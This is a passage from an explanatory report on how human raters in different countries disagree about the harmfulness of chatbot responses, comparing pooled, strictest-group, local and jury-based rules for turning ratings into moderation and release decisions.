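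4. Shuffle the country labels among the raters. If the real gaps are no larger than the shuffled ones, report the pooled median with the distribution. With small panels this doesn't prove that the countries agree.
5. If the real gaps are larger, put the country results first. Add a pooled figure only for a named population, with its weights.
6. If people within a country are still divided and each has rated many items, try a mixture model. Treat the groups as a guess to check with repeated questions and interviews.
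7. If an AI judge will replace the raters, score it against each country's distribution separately.

A team that only wants to rank two models can do less. It needs to have the same raters score both models, then check that the order is the same in each country.

### A minimal honest report

The template below uses the invented response.

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and scale | "How harmful is this response?", from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful) |
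| Raters | 100 living in A and 100 in B, with the language, recruitment method and dates |
| Design | Everyone rated the same response once |
| Pooled result | Median 3; 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30% chose 1 to 5 |
| Results by country | A: median 1 (interval 1 to 2). B: median 5 (interval 4 to 5) |
| Missing answers | Number of "unsure" and skipped answers in each country |
| Sensitivity to the panel | The pooled median is 2 with 60% of raters from A, and 4 with 40% |
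| Limits | Describes these raters; one item can't separate strictness from a specific objection |

Teams often leave out the line on missing answers, although including it takes no extra work. Neuwinger and colleagues include "unsure" and "skip" in the percentages for their safety labels, so readers can see how often people declined to judge.

The sensitivity line is just as rare. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recommends one for panels of AI judges that compare language models. When a panel included one judge from the same model family as a competitor, it disagreed with a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from a balanced panel changed the result in 2.2% to 13.4% of comparisons. A team with human raters can run a similar check in a few minutes by recalculating its results for another mix of countries.

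### How companies and public bodies report ratings

Recent reports from companies and governments usually contain only some of these lines. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked sets of four chatbot answers. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the AI model about 80% of the time. OpenAI breaks this figure down by section of the rules, but not by country.

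About a third of the participants lived in the United States. If everyone counted equally, an average of 80% could mean 80% everywhere, or 90% in the United States and 75% elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that the disagreements reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and it released the data for others to study.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government-backed AI institutes and offices, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK. The institutes and offices tested two models in ten languages on topics such as privacy and violent crime. Human raters found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and the report gives results for each language beside these averages. When a human and an AI judge disagreed, the human verdict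 counted. This rule mattered most in Japanese, where the two disagreed on 18.9% of answers.

However, each language had its own raters, usually only a few, so the design was not crossed. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in the answers, which is reassuring, but some mismatches still come from the raters.

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from the Singaporean government agency IMDA, describes an exercise in which experts from nine Asia-Pacific countries tried to get biased answers from four models by asking everyday questions. Raters confirmed bias in 49.2% of the answers that participants flagged in English and 67.2% of those flagged in regional languages. IMDA takes the gap as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that other factors affect the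 comparison. One such factor is that people affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers, while a rater from each country's own team scored the regional ones.

IMDA also advises teams to consult locally, so that the threshold for "harmful" fits each country's expectations. This is good advice for a decision about one country, but it makes a pooled percentage harder to interpret. The report's main tables combine the nine countries by type of bias, and an answer that counted as biased in Vietnam might not have counted in Japan. The next edition, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), had over 80 participants from 14 countries and tested for data leaks, where local standards probably matter less.

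Some projects remove disagreement before they report results. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual raters checked a sample of 3,000 model answers, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels. When two raters disagree because they hold different values, the final label is the senior reviewer's opinion, and readers can't tell which labels were disputed. By contrast, Petrova and colleagues publish a separate ranking for each group.

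### From a score to a rule

Even with a perfect report, a company would still have to decide what to block. If its policy is to block any response with a median rating of 4 or more, it must choose which raters' median to use.

| Rule | Median used | Country A | Country B | Raters overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3 | Allowed | Allowed | 90 who chose 4 or 5 |
| Strictest group | 5 | Blocked | Blocked | 110 who chose 1, 2 or 3 |
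| Local | 1 in A, 5 in B | Allowed | Blocked | 10 in B who chose 3 |

The last column assumes that people want a response blocked if they rate it 4 or 5. That is a large assumption, because someone can find an insult extremely offensive and still want adults to be free to read it. *D3CODE* cautions in its ethics statement that a group's tendency to find more or less content offensive doesn't necessarily mean the group should have a different moderation policy. It also does not treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's.

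A team can partly address this problem by asking a second question, such as "Should a chatbot give this answer to people in your country?" Each reply would still be one person's view of one answer. OpenAI notes that its participants judged answers in isolation, for example rating erotica without considering children's safety. Its internal reviewers also weighed risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as mass political manipulation. Ratings are evidence for a policy, but the company is still responsible for justifying it on grounds the ratings don't cover.

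The pooled rule sets one standard for everybody, and a small group can't veto what most people accept. But recruitment can decide the outcome. If 60% of the raters had come from B, the company would have blocked the response in both countries.

### The strictest group

Letting the strictest country decide makes most sense for severe and irreversible harms, where wrongly allowing an answer does far more damage than wrongly refusing one. It also protects people in a country whose concerns the other raters don't recognise.

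Applying the veto to everything leads to over-refusal. If one country's majority objects to criticism of religion, people in every other country lose access to that criticism too. The vetoes would also come mainly from a few places. Saakyan and colleagues flagged 485 comments from *D3CODE* that raters in only one quadrant of the cultural map found unsafe. Those raters were in the traditional, survival quadrant for 289 of the comments (60%) and in the secular, survival quadrant for only 12. A cut-off of 4 would produce fewer vetoes than their lower cut-off, but the imbalance would probably remain.

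Chance adds many more responses for which at least one country's median is 4 or more. Suppose 25 people in each country rate a response, and 40% of all people in each country would rate it 4 or 5, so the true median is below 4 everywhere. For this report, I calculated the probability that at least one country's sample would still have a median of 4 or more.

| Countries | Probability of a block |
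|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 20 | 96% |

With 20 countries, the rule would nearly always block a response that most people in each country would allow. Requiring a country's whole 95% interval to be at 4 or above reduces the chance of this from 96% to about 2%. Country B in the main example would still trigger a block, since its interval runs from 4 to 5. However, the team will miss real objections in countries with few raters.

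### Local rules and local minorities

A local rule overrules the fewest raters in the example, and differences between countries' laws sometimes make one almost necessary. In the joint test by public institutes, the Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Vij and colleagues report that this copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there, and a single worldwide label for the prompt would be wrong in at least one country.

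The most serious objection concerns people whom a local majority dislikes. Saakyan and colleagues describe a post that wished Uganda well in its fight against homosexuality. Eleven of the 15 raters in the secular, self-expression quadrant found it harmful, compared with one of the five in the secular, survival quadrant. Five raters are too few to represent a quadrant, but if most people in their countries agreed with them, a local rule would allow the post where gay people have the least local support.

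Local verdicts can also be hard to interpret. One of the comments that most divided the regions in *D3CODE* complained about transgender athletes and students. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab region found it offensive, but most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region and the Sinosphere did not. North American and Arab raters probably objected for different reasons. If a company blocked the comment in both regions, it might be protecting transgender people in one and suppressing discussion of them in the other.

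The usual reply is to limit the local rule with minimum standards that no national majority can lift, such as a ban on incitement and persecution. These standards have to rest on a moral or legal argument, because they exist to override majority votes.

### Giving more weight to the people targeted

Another way to protect minorities is to listen first to the people a text attacks. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of the targeted group bear most of the harm and are likely to know most about it. Their system predicts which group a text targets, then how raters from that group would score it. Its average error in predicting the group's mean rating was 0.59 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.76 for a model that didn't use information about the raters.

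Identifying the target was harder. On 100 texts, the system named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81%. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using its predictions to flag possible mistakes by the majority and send those texts to human moderators, which is safer than letting the predictions decide.

Giving the targeted group larger weights may achieve little. In an invented example, five of a country's 100 raters belong to the group that a joke mocks. All five choose 5, and the other 95 choose 1. The weighted median stays at 1 until each of the five counts for more than 19 other raters, then jumps to 5. It is more honest to report the group's median separately and state whether it can trigger a block. With only five raters from the group, the team would also need to deliberately recruit more.

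The raters in this work were from the United States and Canada, and Fleisig and colleagues point out that people who face serious persecution elsewhere may not be safe if they identify themselves. The rule is therefore least effective for the people who most need it. In the same work, three less intrusive facts (race, social media use and whether a person thinks toxic posts are a problem) predicted ratings about as well as a full set of demographic questions. But a team still has to know who belongs to the group before it can give them a say. Members also disagree with one another, and some texts set two vulnerable groups against each other.

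### Choosing the panel openly

Every pooled score comes from a panel of raters, usually one that nobody chose deliberately. In *jury learning*, the person running a content filter chooses the panel openly. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict how each rater in a dataset would score a new comment. That person sets the makeup of a jury by race, gender, politics or any other recorded trait. The system draws 100 random juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each, and takes the median of the 100 averages.

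A jury of six people from each country would give the invented response an expected score of 3. To raise that to 4, the company would have to give country B ten of the 12 seats. It would have to defend that allocation in public, which is the method's main appeal.

Gordon and colleagues asked people who moderate online communities to design juries for a toxicity filter. They could analyse the juries of 16 moderators, which included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset. Using these juries instead of a standard classifier changed an average of 13.6% of decisions, mostly on comments that raters had already disagreed about more than usual. The standard classifier was also a different and less accurate model, so the 13.6% may partly reflect that difference rather than the choice of jurors.

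Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could fill a jury with racists or leave out the group that a comment attacks, and that a platform could blame its jury for an unpopular decision. They also warn that choosing jurors by traits such as sexual orientation requires records that could leak. They recommend publishing the make-up of each jury and letting the public try out others, and they insist that the organisation stay accountable. Another weakness is that the jurors never see the new comment, so the quality of a jury's decision depends on how well the model predicts their responses.

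Mitchell Gordon later worked on OpenAI's survey, which collected people's views directly. The company kept the final say, adopting some of the proposed changes to its rules and postponing or rejecting others.

### One release for every country

A company that runs its own chatbot can change the product's behaviour by country after release, even if it has one model and must decide once whether to release it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes such an arrangement, with a pilot version for students in Estonia. "Red-line" principles, including bans on helping with terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, apply in every country. Local versions may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires an omission, the user must be told what kind of information is missing and why.

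This policy lets rules vary by country but sets a minimum that applies everywhere, which fits the evidence that countries agree most about the gravest harms. However, users who are told that something is missing still can't see it, so a repressive law can still have much of its intended effect. The policy also sets no level of local disagreement at which an answer should change, so it is unclear how a company would use the country table above.

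A developer that publishes a model's weights, as the makers of both models in the institutes' test did, can't enforce different rules in A and B, because anyone can then run the model anywhere. It could instead set a limit, say 2%, on the share of test responses that raters in any one country find very harmful, and delay the release if a country exceeds it. This applies the strictest-group rule to the whole test instead of to single responses. Chance affects the result less because each share is based on hundreds of responses, but one unusually strict panel could still stop a release. The developer should therefore have a second panel from the same country rate the responses before making a final decision.
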